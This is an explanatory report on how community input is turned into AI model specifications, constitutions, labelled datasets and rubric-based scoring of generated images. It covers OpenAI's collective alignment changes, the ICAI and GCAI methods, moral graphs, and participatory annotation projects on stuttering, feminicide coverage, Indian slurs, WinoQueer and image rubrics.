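| Subject | Outcome | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted | Clarified a permission that already existed |
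| Indirect signs of suicidal intent | In the Spec by October 2025; probably adopted from this process | Matches what the researcher inferred from participants |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | Example in the Spec by October 2025; probably adopted from this process | Matches one of the gaps OpenAI found |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Set aside | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
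| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits what OpenAI already intended, but needs more research and product work |

The first change was small. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in April allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a specific politician, party or campaign, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text covers political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its subject. OwnYourAI's before-and-after comparison omits the old clause about politicians and parties, which makes the change look larger than it was.

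The passage on suicide is more substantial. In the April text, OpenAI told the model not to encourage self-harm and to direct people to help. By October, it had also told the model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person has not mentioned suicide. In the accompanying example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. For pseudoscience, OpenAI added an example in which the model agrees to write a paragraph against conversion therapy for gay and trans people, with a note that such practices are open to criticism.

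Neither addition can be credited to the participants with certainty. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute "several other improvements" in the September 2025 update to the collective alignment process, without listing them. An October update expanded the guidance on mental health, so the October text combines work from several sources. The notes on the October update and on two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, do not credit any change to the process. In March 2026, however, OpenAI still named collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback it was investing in.

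The decision on tailored political content shows a weakness in judging examples one at a time. In one of the Spec's examples, present both before and after the exercise, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. In the approved response, the model gives him general arguments but declines to tailor them to him. Someone who saw only this conversation might well prefer a tailored answer, since the man asked for one. They would not see OpenAI's reason for refusing, which is that anyone who wanted to manipulate such a man could get the same material by pretending to be him. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also bar customers from producing individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one.

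OpenAI similarly notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. These are good reasons to be cautious about the rankings, but participants had no chance to consider them. The study asked people for their own preferences about single conversations, and the company then discounted some answers partly because they did not account for wider effects. A second round could have presented the objection about manipulation and asked participants whether it changed their minds.

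OpenAI has since placed the two refusals at different levels of authority. In April, both rules were at the top level, called Platform. The September update separated a new top level, Root, which nothing in a conversation can override, from a System level, which OpenAI can vary by product or user, for instance by age. By October, the rule on political targeting was at Root level and the rule on erotica was at System level. OpenAI could therefore allow erotica for adults through its own instructions to the model, but it would need a new edition of the Spec to allow tailored political persuasion.

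Publishing a change to the Spec does not immediately change how models behave. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates or produce behaviour that conflicts with them.

### Recovering rules from bare choices

OpenAI had written reasons to work with, but most preference datasets contain only choices. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) infers principles from these choices. It reverses constitutional AI, in which a model uses principles to produce preference labels. According to *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a language model is first given a prompt, two responses and the choice a person made, and proposes principles that might explain the choice. An algorithm groups similar proposals and picks one at random from each group. A model then applies each remaining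 principle to the dataset, and the method keeps those that best predict people's choices.

The result is a short, readable summary of thousands of choices. A developer could use it to check whether a dataset rewards flattery or length before training a model on it. It is much less reliable as a record of why people chose as they did, because many different principles can predict the same choice.

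Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologised for not speaking the language and asked the user to rephrase in English. The other was longer, named the two words it could not interpret and asked for context. The annotator preferred the longer one, explaining that the request for English seemed dismissive and a little snarky, while the longer response was more open to a playful message. Someone who saw only the label could reasonably guess that people like complete and detailed answers, and a model trained on that guess would learn the wrong lesson.

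The ICAI paper acknowledges that several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well. More data helps only if it distinguishes between the rival explanations, such as whether the carer preferred a response for its length or its warmth.

### Adding reasons and general values

Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which Bell and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adds two kinds of qualitative input. The first is people's written reasons for their choices, taken from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of comparisons. These are used to derive "contextual" principles, which concern behaviour people have encountered. The second is people's written survey answers about which principles AI should follow in general, taken from the PRISM dataset and used to derive "general" principles. People who compare ordinary chatbot answers seldom mention serious harm, because existing models rarely produce it,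 so the survey answers can include concerns that the comparisons leave out.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more short principles.
2. An algorithm converts the principles into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and groups them.
3. A language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group.
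4. A scoring rule selects the final principles, half of them contextual and half general. Bell and colleagues used five of each.

The rewriting in the first step already loses material. One survey respondent wrote four sentences asking for AI that is friendly and uplifting, shows "me" nothing vile or unethical, remembers past conversations, and is always respectful. In Bell and colleagues' example, these became three principles, and respect is missing from all three. The respondent's request about what they wished to see also became a rule about what AI should provide to anyone. In another example, an annotator found one response "slightly better" because it gave a clearer plan. The resulting principles call for a clear and detailed plan but leave out that the preference was slight.

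For contextual principles, the final score measures how well a principle predicts people's choices:

score = correct predictions / (choices to which the principle is relevant + 9)

The 9 in the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to 10 choices and predicts all of them correctly scores 10/19, or about 0.53. One that is relevant to 1,000 choices and predicts 700 correctly scores about 0.69, so it ranks higher despite being wrong three times in ten. This protects the constitution from rules that fit a few choices by luck, but it also penalises the carer's exception for failing breathing, which would matter enormously in the very few conversations where it applied.

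General principles can't be tested on how well they predict people's choices, so GCAI ranks them by how tightly the statements in each group cluster, as a stand-in for consensus. This is a poor substitute for asking people, because a few respondents who use the same stock phrase form a tighter group than hundreds who express a shared concern in different words. Bell and colleagues try to protect less common views by grouping the statements with a fairness method in which each group should represent at least three data points. But only five general principles are kept, so a view that has its own group can still be dropped. They suggest that a real constitution might be much longer.

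### Which constitution people preferred

Bell and colleagues ran ICAI on the same preference data and recruited 101 people online to judge the results. Of these, 51 saw both constitutions side by side. For their own use, 41 preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 preferred the ICAI one. For governing AI across the United States, 40 chose GCAI's, 10 chose ICAI's and one was undecided. On moral grounding, 43 people rated the GCAI constitution higher, 2 rated it lower and 6 rated the two equal. Among people who did not rate them equally, 74 per cent rated the GCAI constitution higher on coherence and 71 per cent rated it higher on whether a diverse community could accept it.

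The other 50 participants rated six principles each, one at a time, without seeing the whole constitution. GCAI no longer had an advantage, and average scores slightly favoured ICAI on every question, most clearly on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, by what it covers and how its parts fit together. The comments are consistent with this, since participants most often mentioned factual accuracy when they chose between constitutions, yet the accuracy principle ranked only tenth of twenty when people rated principles separately.

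The result is better evidence for adding general values than for adding annotators' reasons. GCAI added both at once, but all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI, and those themes came mostly from the survey. Fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the survey records and 0.7 per cent of the annotators' explanations, while safety appeared in 10.7 per cent and 2.5 per cent respectively. Someone who noticed that GCAI's rules covered harm and ICAI's mostly covered style would prefer GCAI's, even if the annotators' reasons had not improved the rules about style. To test the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to compare ICAI with a version that added the reasons but not the survey.

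Bell and colleagues also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two resulting models scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBQ, a test for stereotypes. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the GCAI model's responses and 37 per cent of the ICAI model's. The choice of input can therefore affect behaviour considerably, at least where one constitution addresses a danger that the other largely leaves out.

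Neither survey asked the people who had supplied the reasons and values whether the principles reflected what they meant. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and describe GCAI's output as a candidate constitution. They warn against treating its scores as votes of support and advise developers to check the constitution with the people concerned before training a model.

### Letting participants name the values

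In *CALMA* (2025), participants do part of the interpretation themselves. Social scientists who analyse interviews usually "code" them by attaching short labels to passages and then grouping the labels into broader themes. Researchers normally do this after the participants have left, but in CALMA the participants learn to code and identify the values themselves. They produce a set of "axes", the qualities on which their community thinks a model should be judged or trained, in place of standard ones such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A pilot with two communities produced priorities that the usual benchmarks lack.

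This addresses the problem in the "flurk" example because the person who made the judgment also says what it was about. It takes more of each participant's time than ranking four responses, and training participants can influence which categories they look for. An axis is also only part of a specification. If the carer's group named one "not leaving people alone with it", someone would still have to decide how to score responses on it and what to do when it conflicts with accuracy.

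Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to record both the value and the situation in which it applies. Participants discussed with a chatbot how a model should respond to a difficult prompt, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked follow-up questions to get past slogans and positions and find out what the participant would pay attention to in that situation. It then drafted a "value card" with a title for the value and a list of what the participant would pay attention to. The carer's card might list whether the user has anyone else to ask, which facts would help in the next hour, and which signs mean that waiting is dangerous. These details describe a good response much more specifically than "be compassionate" does.

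The cards then become points in a "moral graph". Participants read a story about someone who had moved from one value to another in a particular context, and said whether that person had become wiser. If enough participants agreed that the person had, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context. Values with many arrows leading to them are the strongest candidates for guiding a model in that context. The same value can rank high when a user is in distress and low when a user wants a quick fact, a distinction that a list of general principles cannot record.

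Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested this with 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive prompts. About 89 per cent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these people as experts. Polis's consensus rule left contested statements out of the public constitution, whereas this process began with contested subjects and looked for values that people on different sides could recognise as wiser.

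Participants' satisfaction does not show how a model trained on the graph would behave. The method also relies heavily on the chatbot that interviews people and drafts their cards, and its central question assumes that one value can be wiser than another. Someone who thinks that two values conflict and neither is wiser can decline to endorse an arrow between them, but the graph cannot show what should happen when both apply.

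### What remains in the record

The methods differ most in what someone could look up later, if the resulting rule turned out to be wrong.

| Record | Verdict | Reason | Value | Context | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public dataset | Ranking of four responses | In the participant's words | Only if the participant named it | The prompt and responses | Whether the participant would accept a general rule |
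| The amended Model Spec | None | Only if the drafters added one | Implied by the rule | Sometimes an example | Who wanted the rule and who disagreed |
| ICAI constitution | Used for scoring, then left out | Guessed by a model | Guessed by a model | Mostly removed | Why people chose as they did |
| GCAI constitution | Used for scoring, then left out | Summarised with others | Summarised from survey answers | Mostly removed | Whose reason it was and how strongly they held it |
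| CALMA axes | None | Reflected in the participants' codes | Named by participants | The community and its use of AI | How good a particular response is |
| Moral graph | Which value is wiser | What people pay attention to | On the card | On each arrow | Which of two actual responses people would choose |

A developer can avoid some of these losses by keeping the earlier records and linking each rule to them. OpenAI has published its dataset of participants' input, so another researcher can read the explanations and draft a different rule from the same reactions. ICAI and GCAI could store each principle with the choices and statements that led to it. Someone who objected to a rule about detailed answers could then trace it back to the annotator who had only disliked a snarky reply.

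Other information was never collected. Researchers cannot tell from a participant's ranking of four responses what the participant would have thought of a fifth, or from an explanation of that ranking where the participant would have wanted an exception. Both OpenAI and Bell and colleagues recommend going back to people with the drafted rule, but neither had done so when they published.

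## How do stories and lived experience become labelled data?

To build a labelled dataset, someone writes a label scheme, which is a list of categories with instructions for applying them, has people label the items, and decides what to do when their labels differ. Suppose a developer wanted to label chatbot answers for the fault the carer complained about. The carer could help decide what "fobbing off" covers, supply the morphine example for the instructions, label some answers, or argue with a labeller who saw nothing wrong with a referral. Most people who label data only do the labelling. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a few researchers and engineers write the categories and low-paid workers on online platforms apply them, each working alone.

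Depending on the instructions, labellers may draw on their own experience or have to set it aside. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) uses a distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which labellers apply the project's definition as consistently as they can, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own reading. An annotator's history counts as bias under prescriptive instructions and as useful evidence under descriptive ones, even when both use the same list of categories.

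When labellers disagree, a project may take the majority's choice, hold a discussion or ask an expert. Many projects also calculate an agreement score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. A low score may be due to faulty categories, although people tend to suspect the labellers.

### What labellers know

Sep-28k, the largest English dataset of stuttered speech, contains about 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Its labellers learned to recognise stuttering from written descriptions and sample clips. Their agreement score was 0.11 for prolonged sounds and 0.25 for blocks, in which the speaker gets stuck. Two researchers who stutter later checked 2,621 clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them. In many cases, the labellers had marked ordinary pauses and fillers as stuttering.

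Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, worked with speech therapists and people who stutter to write new guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. Participants improved the guidance by pointing out cues that fluent listeners miss, such as changes in breathing, which developers often trim from recordings before training. But people who stutter and specialist therapists still often heard the same speech differently, so the guidelines did not produce one correct label for every clip.

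Annotators can also leave their experience out of their labels because nobody prompts them to use it. Munir and colleagues tested this with 104 annotators and 30 invented posts about immigration, religion and gender, written so that people with different backgrounds would read them differently. Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read about a local dispute and talked with a chatbot about their own connection to the subject. A model then turned each conversation into a short first-person story, which the annotator could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling.

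The annotators who had recalled their experience rated the posts as more harmful, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78 in the other group. They also agreed with each other less, with an agreement score of 0.066 compared with 0.111, and their ratings were more evenly spread across the scale. In a sample of 240 written explanations, 51 per cent of those written after the conversation relied on the annotator's own experience, group or familiarity with that kind of talk, compared with 21 per cent of those written without it. Recruiting people with relevant experience did not by itself make a clear difference to the harm ratings.

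The higher ratings may partly reflect what annotators thought the researchers wanted, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. The change in the explanations is more informative because it suggests that the same person may label from the literal wording or from experience, depending on how the task begins. But the scheme stayed fixed, so annotators still rated harm as a number from 1 to 5, whatever they remembered.

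### The feminicide news workshops

Gao and colleagues let participants work on the categories as well. They studied news coverage of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. Activists in many countries compile records of these killings from news reports, which often blame the victim or treat each death as an isolated incident. Most of the team had already spent five years on a project with such activists. They wanted a dataset of good and bad reporting practices, which might one day support a tool that points out victim-blaming to editors. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025.

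The team drafted the first taxonomy, or set of categories, from existing guidelines for journalists. These guidelines conflict. For example, some news organisations name victims to honour their memory, while Korean media usually withhold names to protect the family's privacy. The team wrote the draft in English, and its bilingual members translated it into Spanish and Portuguese.

The first workshop took place online in December 2024 with 50 activists, journalists and researchers, of whom 60 per cent spoke Spanish, 32 per cent English and 8 per cent Portuguese. After short talks on AI and data annotation, participants split into single-language groups of five to ten. Each person labelled one to three articles with the draft taxonomy, then discussed the results with the group. The session ended with feedback and a moment to honour victims and survivors. Participants found faults in articles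 that the team had already labelled, including six in one case. The researchers followed their suggestions to extend the task to photographs and add a category for the passive constructions that Spanish-language reports often use to excuse the killer.

The workshop also exposed a mistake that more careful labelling could not have fixed. The English taxonomy gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but Spanish speakers understood the translation as "crimen pasional", a term long used to excuse or justify these killings. The example therefore pointed English speakers towards lurid writing and Spanish speakers towards an excuse for murder, which belongs in a different category. The two sets of labels would still have looked comparable if the team had pooled them.

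Participants also could not agree on whether a report should give the exact location of a killing, since practice differs between jurisdictions. The team gave up on a single taxonomy and held separate workshops, one in Spanish in May 2025 with 31 participants and one in English in July with 14. It grouped people by country or region in rooms of three to five and invited them to bring recent local articles. Some participants led the discussions. Participants in both workshops proposed treating excessive focus on the perpetrator and the lack of a victim-centred narrative as harmful practices. The English-speaking participants also raised terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", while the Spanish-speaking ones stressed the legal definitions of feminicide in Latin American countries.

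Gao and colleagues reproduce transcripts that show how experience altered a definition. A Caribbean group discussed a Cuban report that a man had killed a 17-year-old in a poor settlement with "several machete blows". One participant had labelled the phrase as sensationalism. Another said that naming this weapon in a poor community marks the people there as a violent "other", and that reports treat guns differently. She added that almost all recent feminicides in Puerto Rico involved firearms. The first participant concluded that the definition of "othering" should cover such details, which an outside annotator could have missed while correctly following the old definition.

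Even when participants agree on a category, it can be hard to apply. In the Mexican group, participants discussed an article that repeatedly described the victim as an escort but changed its description of her killer from "client" to "banker". They complained that coverage of feminicide includes almost nothing about perpetrators, and wanted labels for how articles present them, including their occupation. A label for "too much focus on the perpetrator" would have to cover articles that flatter him but exclude those that usefully describe his history of violence. Participants in a European group faced the same difficulty with a report full of forensic detail. They found the detail excessive, but one of them, a researcher, had used such details to piece together a pattern of coercive control.

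### Tactical consensus

Gao and colleagues call their solution "bounding" the context, which means limiting a scheme to people who share the knowledge needed for the dataset. Within those limits, participants can aim for a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough for the technical task and the place where people will use it. They only need categories that they can apply together for a stated purpose, even if they still differ on some aspects of what responsible journalism is.

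This worked better in Spanish than in English because geography mattered more for this dataset than a shared language. Most of the Spanish-speaking participants came from Latin America and could compare countries with related histories. The English-speaking participants came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. One participant explained that English-language coverage in Egypt is usually more progressive than Arabic coverage in the region, so a scheme based on the English articles would miss much of the problem.

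Tactical consensus is a sensible answer to the "crimen pasional" problem, but Gao and colleagues point out that it was easier to reach here because the participants already shared feminist commitments. Bounding also means someone has to decide which groups get their own scheme. The Portuguese speakers had not had a second workshop when the paper appeared, because the team was still considering whether it had the capacity to run one.

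Of the follow-up participants, 18 Spanish speakers and 10 English speakers were then paid to label articles independently, averaging 15.5 each. They had a group chat, weekly meetings and a shared board for proposing further changes. They noticed that the dataset contained few examples of good reporting and looked for more. However, if a scheme changes during labelling, someone has to recheck the earlier articles. If "othering" expands to include weapons and nobody rechecks, the same phrase will have different labels depending on when a person read it. The participants also had only partial control, since the researchers analysed the discussions and revised the taxonomies.

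The researchers also asked whether AI belonged in this work. Participants suggested many possible tools but worried that AI would make stories more alike, remove the humanity from the writing and introduce false information. One participant thought that producing the data might teach people enough about harmful coverage to make the AI system unnecessary. Gao and colleagues came to see AI development partly as a way to bring people together to examine the news, and left open whether anyone should build a tool. Their paper is good evidence of how a community can make categories, but it does not test whether a model can learn them.

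### Slurs and safety prompts in India

Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, also invites people to shape the categories. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) examines two of its datasets. The lead author followed and joined in Tattle's work, mostly online, from April to December 2024, and held 12 interviews with contributors and staff. She saw the decisions up close, but she also helped make some of them.

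One dataset lists more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Each entry records details such as how severe the term is, whether people use it casually and what makes it harmful. In weekly online sessions, eight to ten people from feminist media organisations added and labelled terms in a shared spreadsheet. Contributors noticed that some sexual slurs against women also demean sex work as an occupation, so they proposed adding "profession" to the existing categories, which included gender, caste, religion and class. Without the new category, a labeller could have marked such a slur as gendered and sexualised without recording the insult to sex work.

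The other dataset was a pilot for ML Commons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Tattle was to supply 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely. It brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, for six 90-minute workshops. ML Commons had already divided its safety tests into 12 hazards. Tattle chose hate as the project's first hazard. The group chose "sex-related crimes" as the second, then argued for shifting that category's focus to sexual violence. The change matters because a category built on crimes can leave out abuse that the law does not punish.

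Some contributors discussed real cases and stereotypes, which other contributors or Tattle staff later turned into prompts. This let people contribute a story without first fitting it into a spreadsheet, but it also meant someone else wrote the prompts. Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the industry rate in India, and offered counselling because of the material.

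Chandhiramowuli and colleagues use "reparative" in their title to mean repairing an injustice. They argue that a better dataset may reduce future harm but does not make amends for past neglect, because the people harmed still cannot hold technology companies to account. Tattle had not settled who should control its datasets, or whether social media platforms should get the slur list for free. Most of the contributors interviewed thought Tattle should make these decisions, and leaned towards letting platforms use the data if it might help anyone. One wanted more independence and control. People who can add a category may therefore not have, and some may not want, a say in what happens to the finished dataset.

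### From a survey answer to a pair of sentences

Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) had earlier converted a community's experience into data on a larger scale to build *WinoQueer*, a benchmark that tests language models for prejudice against LGBTQ+ people. They asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, defining harm broadly enough to include violence, bullying and lost jobs. The researchers then read every answer and reduced the most common claims, such as that trans people are predatory, to 182 short phrases.

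A program combined these phrases with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and terms for nine identity groups. It then copied each sentence and replaced the identity with a majority one, as in "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The full benchmark has 45,540 pairs.

The test compares how probable a model finds the words that the two sentences share. For a model that reads from left to right, the score of a sentence S is, apart from a constant factor:

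score(S) = Σ log P(u | all the words before u)

Here u stands for each shared word in turn, and P is the probability the model gives it. In the example, the test measures whether "people are sinful" is more probable after "LGBTQ" or after "Heterosexual". The benchmark reports the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people scores higher. The ideal is 50%, and the 20 models tested in 2023 averaged 66.5%.

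This can show that a model associates a claim more strongly with one group than another, across far more claims than anyone could check by hand. It can't show how much more strongly, because a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. It also doesn't test what a chatbot would say to a frightened teenager. Some templates fit the formula badly. In "I don't like Jessica because she is a lesbian", every shared word comes before the identity, so the formula leaves only the full stop to compare. Felkner and colleagues warn that a low score does not show that the stereotypes are absent, and that nobody has yet defined what a score below 50 means.

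Most of each story is left out of the data. If someone lost a job because a manager believed queer people were predatory, the benchmark would include the belief but not the manager or the job. Recording the belief is still valuable because researchers learn which stereotypes have hurt people. Earlier benchmarks often relied on crowdworkers from the general public for this information.

Extracting the phrases is slow and distressing, particularly for researchers reading about hatred of their own community. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) therefore tested GPT-3.5 on this task. The researchers prompted it once for every phrase a human had found in an answer, which made the task easier than it would be in practice, where nobody would know how many phrases to look for. Only 5.4 per cent of its phrases for WinoQueer exactly matched a human's. Exact matching is a weak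 test because two people might word the same claim differently, but the researchers also read all the phrases, checking for errors such as invented claims and reversed meanings, and judged the quality unacceptable. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

### From eleven examples to eleven thousand

In a newer method, a language model writes synthetic data based on people's examples. Candello, Horesh and colleagues tried it in two one-hour online workshops at IBM, described in *Collaborative Co-Design Practices for Supporting Synthetic Data Generation in Large Language Models* (2025). The 20 people involved, including four moderators, were mostly researchers and engineers at the company, so this was a trial of the method, not a consultation with an affected community.

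In the first session, participants wrote 94 questions that might draw out biased or harmful answers, and the researchers used 33 of them as "seeds" for a model to imitate. A week later, each of four groups received ten machine-written questions and one value: fairness, safety, productivity or explainability. The researchers asked each group to write a bad answer to each question, explain what was wrong with it and write a better one. The finished data would train a small model to repair another model's harmful answers.

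The fairness group wrote 11 pairs of answers. The model generated 33,409 responses using examples from that group, and 11,138 of them passed the researchers' quality filter, or about a thousand for every pair. Any misunderstanding of what a participant meant by fairness could therefore recur many times.

Candello and colleagues report that the synthetic data kept some features of the seeds. Questions had a similar mix of formats and topics, and answers stayed fairly short. These features are weak evidence that the participants' values carried over. A model asked for questions would probably end most of them with question marks whatever the seeds looked like. Without data generated from other seeds for comparison, nobody can tell how much the participants influenced the result. The filter checked whether a response suited its prompt and purpose, but nobody reports asking participants whether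 the new answers expressed what they had meant.

The published examples give some reason for doubt. One human-written pair is about whether men make better parents than women. The improved answer says that gender does not determine who is a good parent, which directly corrects the stereotype. In a synthetic example, a writer asks whether their clothes affect how readers will accept them. The supposedly improved answer says "there must always remain room for creativity" and then discusses fashion trends. It is politer than the bad answer, which tells the writer to buy a new wardrobe, but it neither answers the question nor identifies the prejudice. Two examples are too few to describe the whole dataset, but the researchers chose these to publish.

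Participants also found a single value too narrow, because a poor answer could be both unfair and unsafe. One moderator suggested letting people label answers themselves instead of making them mark each one as aligned or misaligned. Candello and colleagues acknowledge that the final output may not capture disagreements among participants.

### Who could change the categories?

It is sometimes enough for community members to complete a task that researchers have defined. In *AdiBhashaa* (Singh and Kumar, 2025), native speakers translated 20,000 Hindi sentences into each of four Indian tribal languages, and other community members checked the translations and settled disagreements by discussion. The translators could adapt idioms and examples, but the researchers chose the sentences. Defining the task in advance does less damage here than in a dataset about hate, because a Santali speaker can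 translate well without redefining "translation". Starting from Hindi sentences still favours subjects that people write about in Hindi.

| Project | What organisers set | What participants could change | What participants filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminicide news | The subject and a draft taxonomy | Categories, definitions and the choice of articles | Labels on articles |
| Tattle's slur list | The existing categories | The categories; they added "profession" | Slurs and details about them |
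| Tattle's Hindi prompts | A list of 12 hazards, from ML Commons | The second hazard and the focus of its definition | Prompts, or stories that became prompts |
| WinoQueer | Identity groups, templates and the score | None of these | The stereotypes that had harmed them |
| IBM workshops | Four values and the form of the answers | Topics and types of question | Questions and pairs of answers |
| AdiBhashaa | The Hindi sentences | Idioms and examples within a sentence | Translations |

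Participants changed categories where organisers treated the first version as a draft and had the time and money to revise it. The number of participants does not explain these differences, since WinoQueer consulted 295 people and gave them no control over its format, while a handful of people on a video call changed Tattle's slur list. Holding a workshop was not enough either, because the IBM participants talked at length and still had to work within four values. Money for revision is hard to find, and Tattle learned from the ML Commons pilot that funders were unlikely to pay for its approach on a larger scale.

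A community that can rewrite every category may still not have chosen the problem the dataset is meant to address. Some of the journalists who contributed to Tattle's datasets had faced physical violence, and online abuse was not their greatest concern. One of them asked why Tattle was trying to solve online abuse at all.

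## How does a community's idea of a good output become an automatic score?

An image generator can produce far more pictures than any community could look at and label, so a developer who wants to apply the community's standard to new outputs needs an automatic score. In 2026, overlapping teams at Microsoft Research and partner institutions published two ways to make such a score for images. Johnson and colleagues turned workshop discussions into rubrics and had a model judge apply them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes small models that learn to imitate the ratings of one person who speaks for a community.

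### From a remark about walking sticks to a criterion

Johnson and colleagues held online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The UK participants discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Indian participants discussed a board game (Pallanguzhi), a drum (Mridangam), a white and gold saree (Kasavu) and a racing boat (Chundan Vallam). For each picture, participants said whether a company could show it to the public and why. They then listed the features that mattered most.

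The blind participants worked from descriptions that the facilitator read aloud, and most brought a sighted friend or relative who could add detail. A blind member of the research team had written a template for the descriptions, so every description of a cane gave its shape, material and colour. The template may have steered the discussion, since nearly everything in the finished cane rubric concerns those three features.

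Several of the pictured canes looked like walking sticks. Participants explained that mainly sighted people use walking sticks, and they were disappointed that such pictures conveyed nothing of the material culture of blindness. The researchers split statements like this into a visible feature and a justification. They turned the justification into a theme, that the object should not be confused with things used mostly by sighted people, and the feature into a criterion under it, "No wooden walking sticks". Another criterion under the same theme ruled out candy-cane stripes.

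Participants had also imagined holding the canes, which led to the theme that the object must work for a blind person. This theme's five criteria are that the cane is not deformed, has no curved handle, is shaped like a stick about five feet long, has white sections and has a tip at the bottom. A picture passes only if it meets all seven criteria. The six rubrics contain 48 yes-or-no criteria in total.

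The researchers left out features that participants considered less essential or disagreed about. One contested feature was red reflective tape on a guide cane. In the workshops, the researchers had learned that red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind, which is the kind of knowledge they had hoped to gather. Because the rubric has no criterion for the tape, a judge cannot use the rubric to assess whether the tape suits the person in the picture. The dispute could also affect another criterion, because somebody has to decide whether bands of red tape count as a decorative striped pattern. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested criteria risks repeating dominant views.

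Yes/no criteria also fail to capture preferences between acceptable options. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with a braille keyboard over ones with an ordinary keyboard, partly because they wanted the public to see and fund tactile technology, but the rubric accepts either keyboard.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics without input from the workshops. Its saree rubric was much like the community's. Its notetaker rubric required a screen "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Its cane rubric made a red band a standard feature. A developer could start from a machine-written rubric for a well-documented object, but would need people who know the object to find mistakes like these.

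### How closely the rubrics match the participants

Participants disagreed with one another about 33 per cent of the workshop pictures, from 13 per cent for the boat to 63 per cent for the board game. When a researcher applied the finished rubrics by hand, the result matched the majority's judgement for more than 80 per cent of the pictures. As Johnson and colleagues point out, this is not an independent test, because the same judgements were used to write the rubrics.

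Participants also rejected most of the pictures, which makes high agreement easy to reach. They accepted only two of the 16 drum pictures. The rubric rejected all 16, so it matched their judgements 88 per cent of the time despite missing both pictures they accepted. The saree pictures give better evidence, because participants accepted half of them and the rubric still matched their judgements 81 per cent of the time.

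For five of the six objects, fewer pictures passed the rubric than won approval from a majority of participants. Among the sarees, 31 per cent passed the rubric and 50 per cent won majority approval. The rubric requires a picture to meet every criterion, so a single flaw is enough to fail a picture that people might still accept because they like the rest of it.

A rubric may also leave out things its author knows. A colleague who had not dealt with the participants applied the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, and agreed with the rubric's creator on only 64 per cent of the guide canes. They had read some criteria differently. The colleague took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections, while the creator would have accepted one. The saree rubric forbids "heavy embellishments", which the colleague took to rule out any embellishment. The creator remembered that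 participants liked a decorated gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. Better wording would fix both cases, but only after someone had noticed the different readings.

### Why high agreement can mean very little

The model judge, GPT-4o, received a picture and the rubric and marked each criterion 1 or 0. Johnson and colleagues tested it on 300 new pictures from five image generators, using the labels of each rubric's creator as the standard. The judge's overall verdict matched the creator's on 78 to 88 per cent of the pictures, depending on the object. It was too lenient on five of the six objects.

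Those percentages are less impressive than they look because few of the pictures were any good. If a human approves a share p of the pictures, a judge that rejects every picture without looking agrees with the human 1 − p of the time. The human approved 18 per cent of the board game pictures, so rejecting them all would score 82 per cent, better than GPT-4o's 78. The last two columns of this table give these calculations for every object, based on Johnson and colleagues' figures.

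| Object | Human approved | Judge approved | Judge agreed with human | Agreement from rejecting everything | Share of judge's approvals that the human shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | about 77% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | about 25% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | about 33% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | about 36% |
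| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | about 50% |
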